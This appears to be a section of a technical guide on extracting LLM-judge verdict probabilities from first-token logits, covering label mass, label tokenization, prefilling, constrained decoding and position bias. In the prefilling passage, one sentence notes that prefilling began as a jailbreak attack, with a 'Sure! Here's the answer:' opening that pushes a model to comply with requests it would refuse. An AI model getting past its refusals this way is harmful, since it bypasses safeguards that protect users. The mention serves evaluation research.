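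With two labels, $\mu$ is the sum of their probabilities, and the bound simplifies to $P(\text{top label}) > 0.5$. The winner is safe when the full softmax gives it more than half of all the probability. A judge with a label mass below 0.5 can never meet that condition, however strong its preference. A judge with a label mass of 0.60 meets it only when its preference probability is above 0.83 or below 0.17.

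The bound can guarantee which response won, but not the value of the preference probability. If all of the first judge's missing 0.40 belonged to B, its preference probability for A would be 0.54 instead of 0.90. If it all belonged to A, it would be 0.94. For the second judge, the same calculation gives a range from 0.0009 to 0.9999. Averaging preference probabilities into a win rate therefore requires a much higher label mass than determining which response won.

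For a judge, the bound also assumes that replies that open with a label keep it to the end, because it counts all of A's 0.54 as verdicts for A. Wiegreffe and colleagues were scoring complete answers, but a judge that starts with "A" may go on writing and change its verdict.

High label mass is not a sign of good judgement. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared label mass with accuracy in six models of the GPT-3 generation, using various prompts. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, and −0.84 for OPT 30B, which was not. When the prompt showed the answer choices without the question, the models still put 67% of their probability on the choices, on average, up from roughly zero when they saw no choices. Label mass therefore mostly measured whether the model had picked up the format.

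### What the judge was about to write instead

Low label mass means that the judge would probably have started with another token, but it doesn't show which one. That token can be harmless, as with Mistral's missing space, or it can mean that the model is doing a different task.

Guo and colleagues found a clear case of the second kind. They gave models a reading-comprehension question, including its closing instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note would get it right, with five numbers to choose from. On one item, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers together about 5 × 10⁻¹². When allowed to write freely, the model answered "A" and then "50" on the next line. It had answered the quoted question before making the forecast, but the score was read at the position of the first answer. Over 240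 passages, a forecast computed from the probabilities of the five numbers alone predicted the reader's success no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.493 averaged over three Qwen3 models.

A tiny label mass sometimes goes with a useless score, but the restricted P(True) score reached 0.860 on trivia questions where the median label mass was at most 0.00000005. The models were giving a verdict on those questions, but they mostly opened with the prompt's own labels, "(A" or "(B", while the library was looking for "True" and "False". On the exam questions, the models usually began by answering the quoted question instead of giving a verdict, and the restricted score still reached 0.660. Guo and colleagues recommend treating a median label mass below 0.5 as a warning, reading the model's unrestricted output, and then checking the score against the outcome it is supposed to predict.

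The judge's written reply is worth reading even when label mass is high. OpenCompass, a toolkit for running benchmarks, includes 131 configurations in which a language model grades answers. In 27 of them, the prompt quotes a question with lettered options, and the software takes the first capital A or B in the judge's reply as its verdict, A for correct and B for incorrect. Guo and colleagues ran one of these with Llama-3-8B as the judge and compared two orderings of the quoted options in 500 cases. The judge gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the right option had the same letter as the wrong verdict, but only once when the right option was C or D. In many of those 44 cases, the judge was presumably answering the quoted question. Label mass can be high in such cases because the letter the judge writes is still a valid label.

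### First tokens and written answers in multiple-choice tests

Evaluators of multiple-choice tests met this problem before anyone studied it in judges. Scoring only the option letters made sense for early language models, which often didn't follow instructions well enough to produce a readable answer. Chat models do produce readable answers, but these sometimes differ from the option letter with the highest first-token probability.

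*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the option with the most probable letter differed from the option in the written answer for six chat models. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. Some replies opened with "Sure!", and many were refusals. The 7B model refused about half of the questions, and refusals were a major cause of the mismatch even though "Refused" was one of the lettered options.

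Stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatch, but showing the model an example did not. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time judged by its first token, while its written answers were spread much more evenly.

The mismatch also lowered accuracy on exam questions. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on MMLU by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), reported a larger gap for Gemma 7B, which scored 50.8% by written answers and 30.2% by first tokens. Gemma usually started its reply by repeating the word "Answer:", so the first token held no answer. Reading a later token helped only slightly. Where mismatch was high, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options.

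These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the problem persists in newer models. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that Llama-3.1-8B began its reply with a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Writing the start of the reply for the model raised this to 99.3%, and the next section covers this remedy.

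### Judges that do not open with a label

Villuri and colleagues studied the same question in pairwise judges. They had five open models (Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) compare responses from two benchmarks. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, mostly for technical questions that invite step-by-step work, and LLMBar has 419 shorter pairs that test whether a response follows its instruction. They showed each judge every pair in both orders, with a prompt that told it to answer with exactly one character.

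Each judge gave two verdicts. The first-token verdict was the label with the larger logit. For the generated verdict, the judge wrote up to 500 tokens, and a parser looked for phrases such as "the answer is X". If the parser found nothing, the judge got a second try with 1,500 tokens.

They call a pair compliant if the judge's most probable first token was a label in both orders. This test is cruder than label mass because it uses only the top token. A judge that gives A and B 0.30 each and "The" 0.40 fails it despite a label mass of 0.60. In practice the two tests rarely give different results, and in Guo and colleagues' data they differed on 13 of 1,024 readings.

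The table gives the compliance rate in eight of the ten conditions and how often the verdict flipped when the two responses swapped places. The last column replaces the first-token reading with the generated verdict wherever the judge would not have started its answer with a label.

| Judge | Benchmark | Labels | Compliance rate | Flips, first-token read | Flips, generating where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
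| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

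With the labels X and Y, the three Qwen3 judges failed to open with a label on 12% to 49% of the JudgeBench pairs. Model size doesn't predict the rate, since the 4B model complied more often than both the smaller and the larger model. Knowing which model is used isn't enough to predict it either. Qwen3-8B's compliance rose from 50.6% to 100% when only the benchmark changed, and to 67.6% when only the labels changed. Llama-3.1-8B complied on 99.8% of pairs here, but opened with a valid letter on 9.5% of exam questions under Cappelletti and colleagues' prompt. An evaluator therefore has to measure compliance on the actual prompt and data, which takes one pass of the model per presentation and no labelled examples.

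### What the first-token read returns on those pairs

Across the five conditions combined, Qwen3 judges had 924 non-compliant pairs on JudgeBench. The first-token read flipped on 829 of them (89.7%), and the generated verdict flipped on 439 (47.5%). On 420 pairs, only one of the two flipped, and in 405 of those cases it was the first-token read.

With two labels and no ties, a verdict flips when the judge picks the same slot twice. Suppose response R is in slot 1 and response S is in slot 2, and then they trade places. A judge that picks slot 1 both times has chosen R and then S. The flip rate is therefore the rate at which the judge picks the same slot regardless of which response is in it. In 827 of the 829 flips, the first-token read picked slot 1 both times. When these judges were not about to output a verdict, reading one from their label logits nearly always gave the response shown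 first.

The generated verdicts on the same pairs were also poor. They flipped on 47.5% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin, and accuracy on these pairs was near chance with both methods. This explains why the choice of method changed the flip rate by up to 22 percentage points over a whole benchmark but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions (the largest change was 6.7 points). A judge that always picks the first slot flips on every pair and is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy is 50%. A judge that tosses a coin is also 50% accurate but flips half as often.

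Villuri and colleagues conclude that the first-token read misleads people who audit judges more than people who use them. An auditor who measures position bias from the first token will overstate the bias in the judge's written verdicts, so they suggest treating such figures as upper bounds. That seems right for their data, but the conclusion that users are misled less needs two qualifications. First, if a user shows each pair only once, with the same system always in the first slot, that system would win most of the non-compliant pairs. (Averaging over both orders, which a later section covers, largely prevents this.) Second, accuracy had little room to fall, because these small judges could not identify the better response on the non-compliant pairs. By contrast, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B could often answer their exam questions correctly, and the first-token read lowered their accuracy by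 about 6 and 21 points respectively. A strong judge that tends to give an explanation before its verdict might lose accuracy in the same way.

### Opening with one label and concluding with the other

Even when a judge's first token is compliant, its final verdict can differ. Villuri and colleagues took 300 compliant pairs for each of four judges, let the judges keep writing, and compared the opening label with the conclusion. Qwen3-4B changed its label on 15 of the 271 pairs with a readable conclusion (5.5%), Phi-3.5-mini on 14 of 257 (5.4%), and Qwen3-8B on 8 of 285 (2.8%). Llama-3.1-8B did not change its label on any of 300 pairs. When a judge did change its label, it typically opened with "X", worked through the comparison, and decided in favour of Y.

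A high compliance rate does not ensure that a judge will keep its opening label. Phi-3.5-mini opened with a label on 97.1% of pairs and still changed it about as often as any judge in the group. The reported correlation between compliance and label changes is almost zero, although four judges are too few to establish much. The comparison also does not show whether the opening label or the later one was correct more often.

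Cappelletti and colleagues describe a related error in which the first token is mistaken for an answer, as when a reply begins "A possible answer could be C". The same error can occur with a judge that uses the labels A and B whenever its reply starts with the article "A".

The bound on the missing probability is weaker when some replies open with one label but end in favour of the other. In the earlier example, A had 0.54 and the missing probability was 0.40, so A would stay 0.04 above one half even in the worst case, where all the missing probability went to B. If 5.5% of the replies that open with A ended in favour of B, A's share would fall to 0.51, and A would still narrowly win in the worst case. If more than 7.4% did, A would lose in the worst case.

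### A cheaper compromise, and the limits of the evidence

Since the two methods differ mainly on non-compliant pairs, Villuri and colleagues propose reading the first token and generating a full reply only when the most probable token is not a label. Across their ten conditions, this required 1,678 generations for 11,596 presentations, 85.5% fewer than generating every reply. The result matches full generation except where a judge changes its label, so they put its fidelity at 94.5% to 100%. The method only partly helps someone who wants probabilities, because the generated replies give a letter without a probability.

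The 924 pairs are narrower evidence than they appear to be. Llama-3.1-8B contributed one non-compliant pair and Phi-3.5-mini 18, so only one model family had enough such pairs to measure the effect. Three of the five pooled conditions use the same judge on the same benchmark with different labels, so some pairs appear more than once. The analysis omits 88 presentations in which the parser found no verdict even after 1,500 tokens. The prompt required a single character, so the generated verdicts come from judges that did not follow it, and a prompt that invited reasoning would probably lower compliance further.

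None of the judges had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may well follow the one-character instruction more reliably. But a large model can still have a low label mass. When Guo and colleagues ran the P(True) prompt on Qwen2.5-72B, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about one in a million on the exam questions.

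## Choosing labels and prompts so that the first token is the verdict

Label mass can be low because the judge is about to write its verdict in a form the evaluator isn't reading. In that case, the evaluator can fix the problem by changing the prompt, the labels or the list of tokens to read, without changing the judge.

### A template that asks for brackets

In Badshah and colleagues' template, the letter goes inside double square brackets, but their recipe reads the bare letters. The prompt stops after the two answers, so a judge that follows the template will write the brackets first. Many tokenizers have a single token for two opening brackets, so the letter would be the second token of the reply.

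According to the paper's appendix, the researchers read the probabilities at the first token. The appendix doesn't specify whether they had already supplied the opening brackets, and the paper links to no code that would show this. If they had, they read the probabilities in the right place. Otherwise, if the judges followed the format, the probabilities come from a position where the judge was about to write a bracket. The judges may also have ignored the format and written only the letter.

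The results don't show whether the label probabilities were read at the verdict token either. With each pair shown in one order, the four judges picked the response that humans preferred on 73% to 88% of pairs in the three main benchmarks. That is far better than chance, but Guo and colleagues' restricted score also worked well on trivia questions, even though the label mass was close to zero. Reporting the median label mass for each judge would have answered the question.

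Anyone who reuses the template can avoid doubt about which token holds the verdict by asking for a bare letter, or by supplying the opening brackets and reading the token after them. They can also let the judge write its short reply and read the log-probabilities at the position where the letter appears. This uses a few more tokens, but it works with any API that returns log-probabilities for generated text, as long as the list of top tokens at that position includes the letter the judge didn't choose.

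### The space before the letter

A single-letter label has two common token forms, one with a leading space and one without. In Llama 3.1's tokenizer, "D" has the ID 35 and " D" has the ID 423, and the model computes a separate logit for each. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the next token is usually the space and the letter together. If the prompt already ends with that space, the letter has to come without one.

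Published evaluations use both conventions. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared them on 15 models with the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They either ended the prompt in a space and read the bare letters, or ended it at the colon and read the letters with a leading space. The second convention gave higher accuracy for all 15 models, a statistically significant difference for 13 of them, and lower calibration error for 12.

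| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space in label | ECE, space in prompt | ECE, space in label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 0.011 | 0.007 |

The models in the last two rows swap ranks when the space moves. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was the best of the 15 models with the space in the prompt, and Qwen 2.5 72B was the best with the space in the label. The largest effect was on another dataset, HellaSwag, where moving the space raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy by more than 11%.

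The likely reason is that tokenizers normally attach a space to the word after it, so a model rarely sees a lone space followed by a letter during training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend tokenizing the space together with the letter. They tested multiple-choice questions, not judging tasks, so the size of the effect may be different for a judge.

Number labels behave differently in Llama 3.1, whose tokenizer splits " 1" into a space and a digit. The last token is therefore the same with or without the leading space, and the model scored 62.2% either way. But if the prompt ends in "Answer:" and the labels are 1 and 2, the next token is the space, so an evaluator who reads the digits' logits there is reading them one position too early. With such a tokenizer, the prompt should end with the space.

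A short check catches most of these errors before any judging starts. The evaluator tokenizes the prompt alone, then tokenizes it again with each label attached:

```
ids   = tokenize(prompt)
ids_A = tokenize(prompt + label_A)
ids_B = tokenize(prompt + label_B)

ids_A must equal ids plus one extra token
ids_B must equal ids plus one extra token
```

The two extra tokens are the ones to read. The check fails if the prompt ends in a space and the label is a letter, because the tokenizer merges the space with the letter and changes the end of the prompt. It also fails if a label needs two tokens. The check can't show which form of the label the model would write by itself. Mistral's missing space, described in the previous section, could pass the check and would show up only in the label mass.

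### Adding up the forms of a verdict

Instead of choosing one form, an evaluator can pool several, as the previous section described. Gulati and Wunder, who had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judge solutions to maths problems, defined a set of tokens for each verdict, $V_{\text{yes}}$ and $V_{\text{no}}$, and computed

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{yes}}} P(v)}{\sum_{v \in V_{\text{yes}}} P(v) + \sum_{v \in V_{\text{no}}} P(v)}$$

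where $P(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ under the full softmax. The same formula works for A and B. The log-odds are then no longer the difference between two logits, but the difference between two pooled ones:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = \ln\sum_{v \in V_A} e^{z_v} - \ln\sum_{v \in V_B} e^{z_v}$$

Suppose "A" has a logit of 20 and " A" has 18, while "B" and " B" both have 19. The bare letters alone give log-odds of 1 and a preference probability of 0.73 for A. Pooling each letter's two variants with log-sum-exp gives logits of 20.13 for A and 19.69 for B, so the log-odds fall to 0.43 and the probability to 0.61.

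The list of forms is easy to get wrong. When Gulati and Wunder accepted any token with a matching beginning, 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary counted as "no", including " not" and " November". Across their six combinations of model and dataset, prefix matching and exact matching never differed by more than about 0.001 in AUROC, presumably because the judge gave those stray tokens almost no probability. Prefix matching would be much riskier with the labels A and B, because a judge that doesn't start with a label could plausibly start with "Although", "Answer", "Both" or "Based".

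Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (*TABSHAP*, 2026) applied the same idea to a model that classifies table rows. They added up the probabilities of forms such as "Yes" and " yes" among the ten most probable tokens, then rescaled the totals to sum to 1. They argue that a score based on a single token ID is unstable, but they don't report a comparison of the two methods.

Pooling the probabilities of a label's different forms can only recover verdicts that begin at the position read. If the judge is about to write "The better response is A", the next token is "The", so adding more forms of A to the pool won't recover the verdict.

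### Labels that span several tokens

Labels such as "Summary A" and "Summary B" share their first token, so code that looks up only that token would compare the logit for "Summary" with itself and return exactly 0.50 for every pair.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, handle such labels by arranging them in a tree. Each path from the root to a leaf spells out one label, token by token. At every point where the paths divide, they run the model with the partial label added to the prompt and apply a restricted softmax to the tokens that could come next. A label's probability is the product along its path:

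$$P(y) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

In their example, the labels are "card_arrived", "card_declined", "card_in_transit" and "cash_transferred". The first run compares "card" with "cash". The second adds "card" to the prompt and compares "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in". Only one label starts with "card_in", so the last step has probability 1 and needs no run. The probabilities of the four labels always sum to 1.

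For a judge with two labels, the tree is usually simple. "Summary A" and "Summary B" differ only after "Summary", so the evaluator starts the reply with that word and reads the probabilities of A and B for the next token. In the bracketed format, both labels share the opening brackets, so the evaluator starts the reply with those instead.

Things get less simple when the branches differ, as they do if the labels are "Response A", "Response B" and "Tie". Suppose the full softmax gives "Response" 0.40 and "Tie" 0.10 at the first position. After "Response", it gives A 0.45 and B 0.05, with the other half going to continuations that aren't labels. The tree rescales at each step. "Response" gets 0.80 and "Tie" 0.20, and the 0.80 then splits into 0.72 for A and 0.08 for B. An evaluator could instead multiply the full probabilities first and rescale once at the end:

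| Method | Response A | Response B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling at each step | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Rescaling once at the end | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The second row gives the probability of each verdict given that the judge writes one of the three labels, which is what the preference probability means in the two-label case. The first row does not account for the half of replies starting with "Response" that would not have become a label. Both methods give the same ratio of A to B, so the difference matters only when labels branch off from each other at different tokens.

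Dhar and colleagues worked on classification tasks such as intent and toxicity detection. The only evidence that their method suits LLM judges is that the arithmetic is the same.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding allows only the permitted labels by setting all other tokens' logits to minus infinity before the software picks a token. If the labels span several tokens and the software does this at each token, sampling at temperature 1 produces verdicts at the rates in the first row of the table above.

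Forcing the model to answer A or B guarantees a readable reply, but it doesn't help if the logits are read at the wrong position. The prompt is the same, so the model computes the same logits for A and B. If the model would have written a bracket first, the software forces a letter in its place, and the probabilities are the same as those from an ordinary softmax restricted to the two labels.

The returned log-probabilities also need checking, because they may omit a label. Dhar and colleagues found that vLLM's allowed-tokens setting restricts the text the model generates but not the raw log-probabilities vLLM returns. An evaluator who allows only A and B and requests the top two log-probabilities may therefore get a valid "A" but no value for B, because a blocked token was more probable than B. Requesting more log-probabilities slows vLLM down. Dhar and colleagues changed two lines of vLLM's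 source code (version 0.19.0) to apply the restriction to the raw log-probabilities too, so the labels always rank first.

Blocking every token except the labels makes the label probabilities sum to 1 by construction, so they can't be used to monitor label mass, the total probability the model gives the labels when no tokens are blocked. Label mass can still be measured by running a sample of prompts without the block.

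### Writing the start of the reply

Prefilling changes the logits because it changes the text the model is continuing. The evaluator places a short phrase, such as "The better response is", after the marker that opens the model's reply and reads the next token. The model treats the phrase as something it has already written. Safety researchers first studied the technique as an attack, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

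Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on 14 multiple-choice benchmarks with eight open models. They began each model's answer with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", followed by a space. They compared this with reading the first token without a prefill and with putting an instruction in the prompt instead.

| Model | MMLU, plain read | MMLU, instruction in prompt | MMLU, prefilling | Average gain from prefilling, 14 benchmarks |
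|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 62.1% | 57.0% | 63.9% | 1.8 points |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 2.4 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 3.0 points |
| Zephyr-7B | 57.5% | 55.9% | 58.8% | 3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% | 6.0 points |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 7.3 points |
| Gemma-7B | 45.9% | 48.1% | 52.4% | 14.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 25.9 points |

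Prefilling raised MMLU accuracy for all eight models. The instruction helped Gemma-2-9B almost as much, but it lowered accuracy for four of the others. On Moral Stories, a test of moral decision-making, however, prefilling lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%.

Prefilling can change how a reply starts much more than it changes accuracy. It got Llama-3.1-8B to open with a valid letter on nearly every MMLU question, but accuracy rose by only 5.3 points. The read without prefilling had already compared only the option letters, and the correct one ranked first most of the time.

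None of the 14 benchmarks is a judging task, so the gains don't show how much a judge would improve. Prefilling is still the first remedy to try with an open-weight judge, since it takes almost no extra work and the label mass is an immediate check on whether it worked. Prefilling also makes it less likely that an opening "A" is the article rather than the label.

The phrase needs some thought. If it ends in a space, the evaluator should read the bare letters, and if it doesn't, the letters with a space. "The better response is" fits A and B but leaves little room for a tie, so a prompt that allows ties needs something more neutral, such as "Verdict:". Prefilling also makes the judge commit at once, even if it would otherwise have worked through the comparison first. (A later section covers verdicts that follow reasoning.)

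### A single letter with no competition

Getting the judge to write a bare letter doesn't guarantee a graded probability. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied judges that check a claim against evidence and choose one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. Judges often chose "supports" or "refutes" when the correct verdict was "conflicting". Xu told a judge to answer with a single letter so that the first token's probabilities would show whether "conflicting" had been a close second in those cases.

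The most probable alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of text. The other three verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, or probabilities between about 4 in 100 billion and 1 in 10 trillion. In some replies, the chosen letter wasn't the first token.

A restricted softmax would drop the punctuation and return a number here too. If the chosen letter had a probability near 1, the result would be within about one part in ten billion of 1, so every verdict would look certain. Xu treats the attempt as a failed measurement, which seems right if the aim was to learn whether "conflicting" was a serious competitor. The tiny differences between such values might still rank right verdicts above wrong ones, as they did in Guo and colleagues' trivia experiment, but Xu didn't test this. Xu also doesn't name the model, so the result shows that this failure can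 happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### What an API returns

An evaluator who uses an API can apply these remedies only as far as the provider allows. Many commercial models return no token probabilities. For models that do, Gulati and Wunder describe 20 tokens per position as the typical cap, and Dhar and colleagues report the same maximum for a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may have different limits, so the evaluator has to check the documentation for the exact model.

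Access to log-probabilities can also depend on who hosts the model. Xu first ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through a host that didn't return them, so had to switch to another. With the same prompts and greedy decoding, the verdicts from the two hosts matched on only 217 of 279 claims (78%). On the second host, 28 verdicts changed from "supports" or "refutes" to "conflicting", and only 5 changed the other way. This comparison covers one model on two hosts, but it suggests that an evaluator who switches hosts to get log-probabilities should also rerun the verdicts there instead of attaching the new probabilities to the old verdicts.

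Prefilling through an API works only if the provider accepts a request that ends in a partly written reply. A quick test is to end the request with a label's opening brackets. If the model continues with the letter, prefilling works. If it writes the brackets again, the API probably treated them as a finished message.

A cap matters most when the losing label doesn't make the list. An earlier section used the last token returned to limit how probable the missing label can be. The probability of the winning label sets a limit too. If an API returns $K$ tokens, including A but not B, then B and the other $K-1$ tokens have to share what A leaves over. B is the least probable of them, so it has at most $(1-P(A))/K$, and

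$$p_A \ge \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + (1-P(A))/K}$$

| Probability of A under the full softmax | Lowest possible $p_A$, top 5 returned | Lowest possible $p_A$, top 20 returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

These are worst cases, and the actual probability of the last token on the list usually gives a tighter bound.

With 20 tokens, the possible error in the probability is small whenever A is likely. But rescaling over the remaining labels gives A a probability of exactly 1, so its log-odds are infinite and stay infinite when divided by a temperature. An evaluator who plans to correct the probabilities later can give the missing label the log-probability of the last token returned. This slightly understates the judge's confidence but keeps the log-odds finite.

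Gulati and Wunder measured the effect of the cap by discarding everything outside the top 20 from their open models' output. The AUROC changed by less than 0.0001 in all six combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that the cap does little harm when verdicts only need to be ranked. It is weaker evidence that the cap leaves the probabilities themselves unchanged, because AUROC depends only on their order, and a verdict whose rival has dropped off the list was usually near the top of the ranking already.

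When neither label was on the list, they assigned 0.5. This happened on at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any combination, so it made no difference to their results. With a less compliant judge, the same rule would fill the data with 0.5s that look like even splits but mean the judge was about to write something else, so recording those pairs as missing is safer.

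## How answer order and label preference shift the probability

The preference probability for a response can change when the two responses swap positions, even if the first token is the verdict. A judge may favor a position in the prompt (position bias) or a label token (label bias). The usual prompt does not separate these biases, because the first response is always labeled A and the second B.

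### A quality difference plus a lean

A simple model treats the log-odds as a sum. Let $d$ be how strongly the judge prefers response R to response S on their content, and let $b$ be its lean toward whichever response comes first. The log-odds in favour of R are then

$$L_1 = d + b \ \text{ (R first)}, \qquad L_2 = d - b \ \text{ (R second)}$$

A negative $b$ means the judge leans toward the second slot. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fit this model to 21 LLM judges, with a separate $b$ for each. Davidson and Beaver first published the model for paired comparisons in 1977.

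Suppose $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$. With R first, the log-odds are 2.5 and the preference probability for R is 0.92. With R second, they are −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. An evaluator who runs only one order therefore records a confident win for R if R comes first, or a fairly confident win for S if R comes second.

Running both orders separates the two quantities:

$$d = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{2}$$

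Here $d$ is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. Many evaluators average the two probabilities instead of the log-odds, which gives 0.55.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

With two labels, the mean probability and the mean log-odds always give the same winner. The mean probability is above one half when $\sigma(L_1) + \sigma(L_2) > 1$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Since $1 - \sigma(L_2) = \sigma(-L_2)$, this is the same as $\sigma(L_1) > \sigma(-L_2)$, and so as $L_1 + L_2 > 0$, which means the mean log-odds is positive. The proof doesn't use the additive model, so it holds for any two log-odds a judge produces.

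The two averages differ in confidence. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities pulls the result toward one half whenever there is a lean and the judge isn't indifferent. The table shows the effect for $d = 0.5$.

| Lean $b$ | R first | R second | Mean of probabilities | From mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
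| 4 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Near an even split, averaging multiplies the probability's distance from one half by about $1 - D^2$, where $D = \tanh(b/2)$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same factor in *OSCAR* and interpret $D$ as the judge's chance of picking the first slot minus its chance of picking the second when the two responses are equally good. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$, so averaging leaves only 36% of its sensitivity to quality.

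Position bias can distort comparisons between judges. Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its written verdicts respond to differences in quality. When they averaged over both answer orders and left position out of the statistical model, the estimated sensitivity was 54% of its position-adjusted value for Llama 4 Scout and 71% for Gemma 3n E4B. An evaluator who drops the judges with the lowest estimates could therefore drop one that distinguishes quality well but strongly favours one answer position.

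Both averages are valid, but they measure different things. The mean probability, 0.55 in the example, is the chance that this judge would pick R if a coin toss decided the order. The other average, 0.62, is the probability the judge would give R without its order or label preference, if the additive model is right.

Averaging log-odds can let one extreme reading dominate the result. If one order gives R a probability of 0.9999 and the other gives 0.05, the mean log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.96, while the mean probability is 0.525. A missing label assigned zero probability would determine the result regardless of the other reading.

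When there is a tie label, averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-probabilities can also produce different winners. Suppose one answer order gives R 0.90, S 0.01 and a tie 0.09, and the other gives R 0.01, S 0.60 and a tie 0.39. R has the highest mean probability, at 0.455. Averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling makes the tie win with 0.52, because its probability is not very low in either order.

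### Bidirectional Preference Entropy

Badshah and colleagues average probabilities, and they call the uncertainty score they build from them Bidirectional Preference Entropy (BPE). The judge scores the pair in both orders. The evaluator reads the probability of A when R comes first and the probability of B when R comes second, so that both numbers refer to R, and takes their mean:

$$\bar{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}\bigr)$$

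Forgetting to change the label is an easy mistake. In the running example, reading A both times would give 0.92 and 0.82. Their mean of 0.87 would look like a clear win for R, but it only measures the judge's lean toward the first slot.

R wins if $\bar{p}$ is above one half. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the averaged probability:

$$s = -\bigl[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\bigr]$$

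The entropy is largest at an even split, where it is about 0.693, and falls to zero at certainty. A $\bar{p}$ of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20, and the 0.55 from the example has 0.69, almost the maximum. Badshah and colleagues use the entropy to decide which verdicts to accept, which a later section covers. For ECE and AUROC, they use the winner's averaged probability as the confidence. Entropy and confidence give the same ranking of pairs from most to least certain, so the ranking comes from the averaging, and taking the entropy only changes the scale.

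The closest alternative they tested counts votes. It also runs both orders, but its confidence is the rate at which the two verdicts agree. With two votes, the share that favours the winner can only be 1 or one half. Badshah and colleagues had both methods choose the winner by the same rule, so their accuracy is identical by construction and only the confidence differs. The results on MT-Bench were:

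| Judge | Accuracy, both methods | ECE, counting agreement | ECE, BPE | AUROC, counting agreement | AUROC, BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.656 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.6% | 0.204 | 0.174 | 0.679 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.4% | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.706 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.7% | 0.169 | 0.145 | 0.717 | 0.744 |

In the main comparison, BPE had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than counting agreement in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. The only exception in the additional tests was Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBench, where counting agreement had a slightly higher AUROC (0.589 against 0.583) but a much higher ECE.

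Part of the ECE advantage is unsurprising, because counting agreement gives full confidence to every pair on which the orders agree, and these judges are often wrong on such pairs. Averaging probabilities also lowers confidence, which reduces ECE for any overconfident judge even if the lower values are uninformative. The AUROC results are better evidence that the probabilities add information, because lowering every confidence by the same rule would leave AUROC unchanged.

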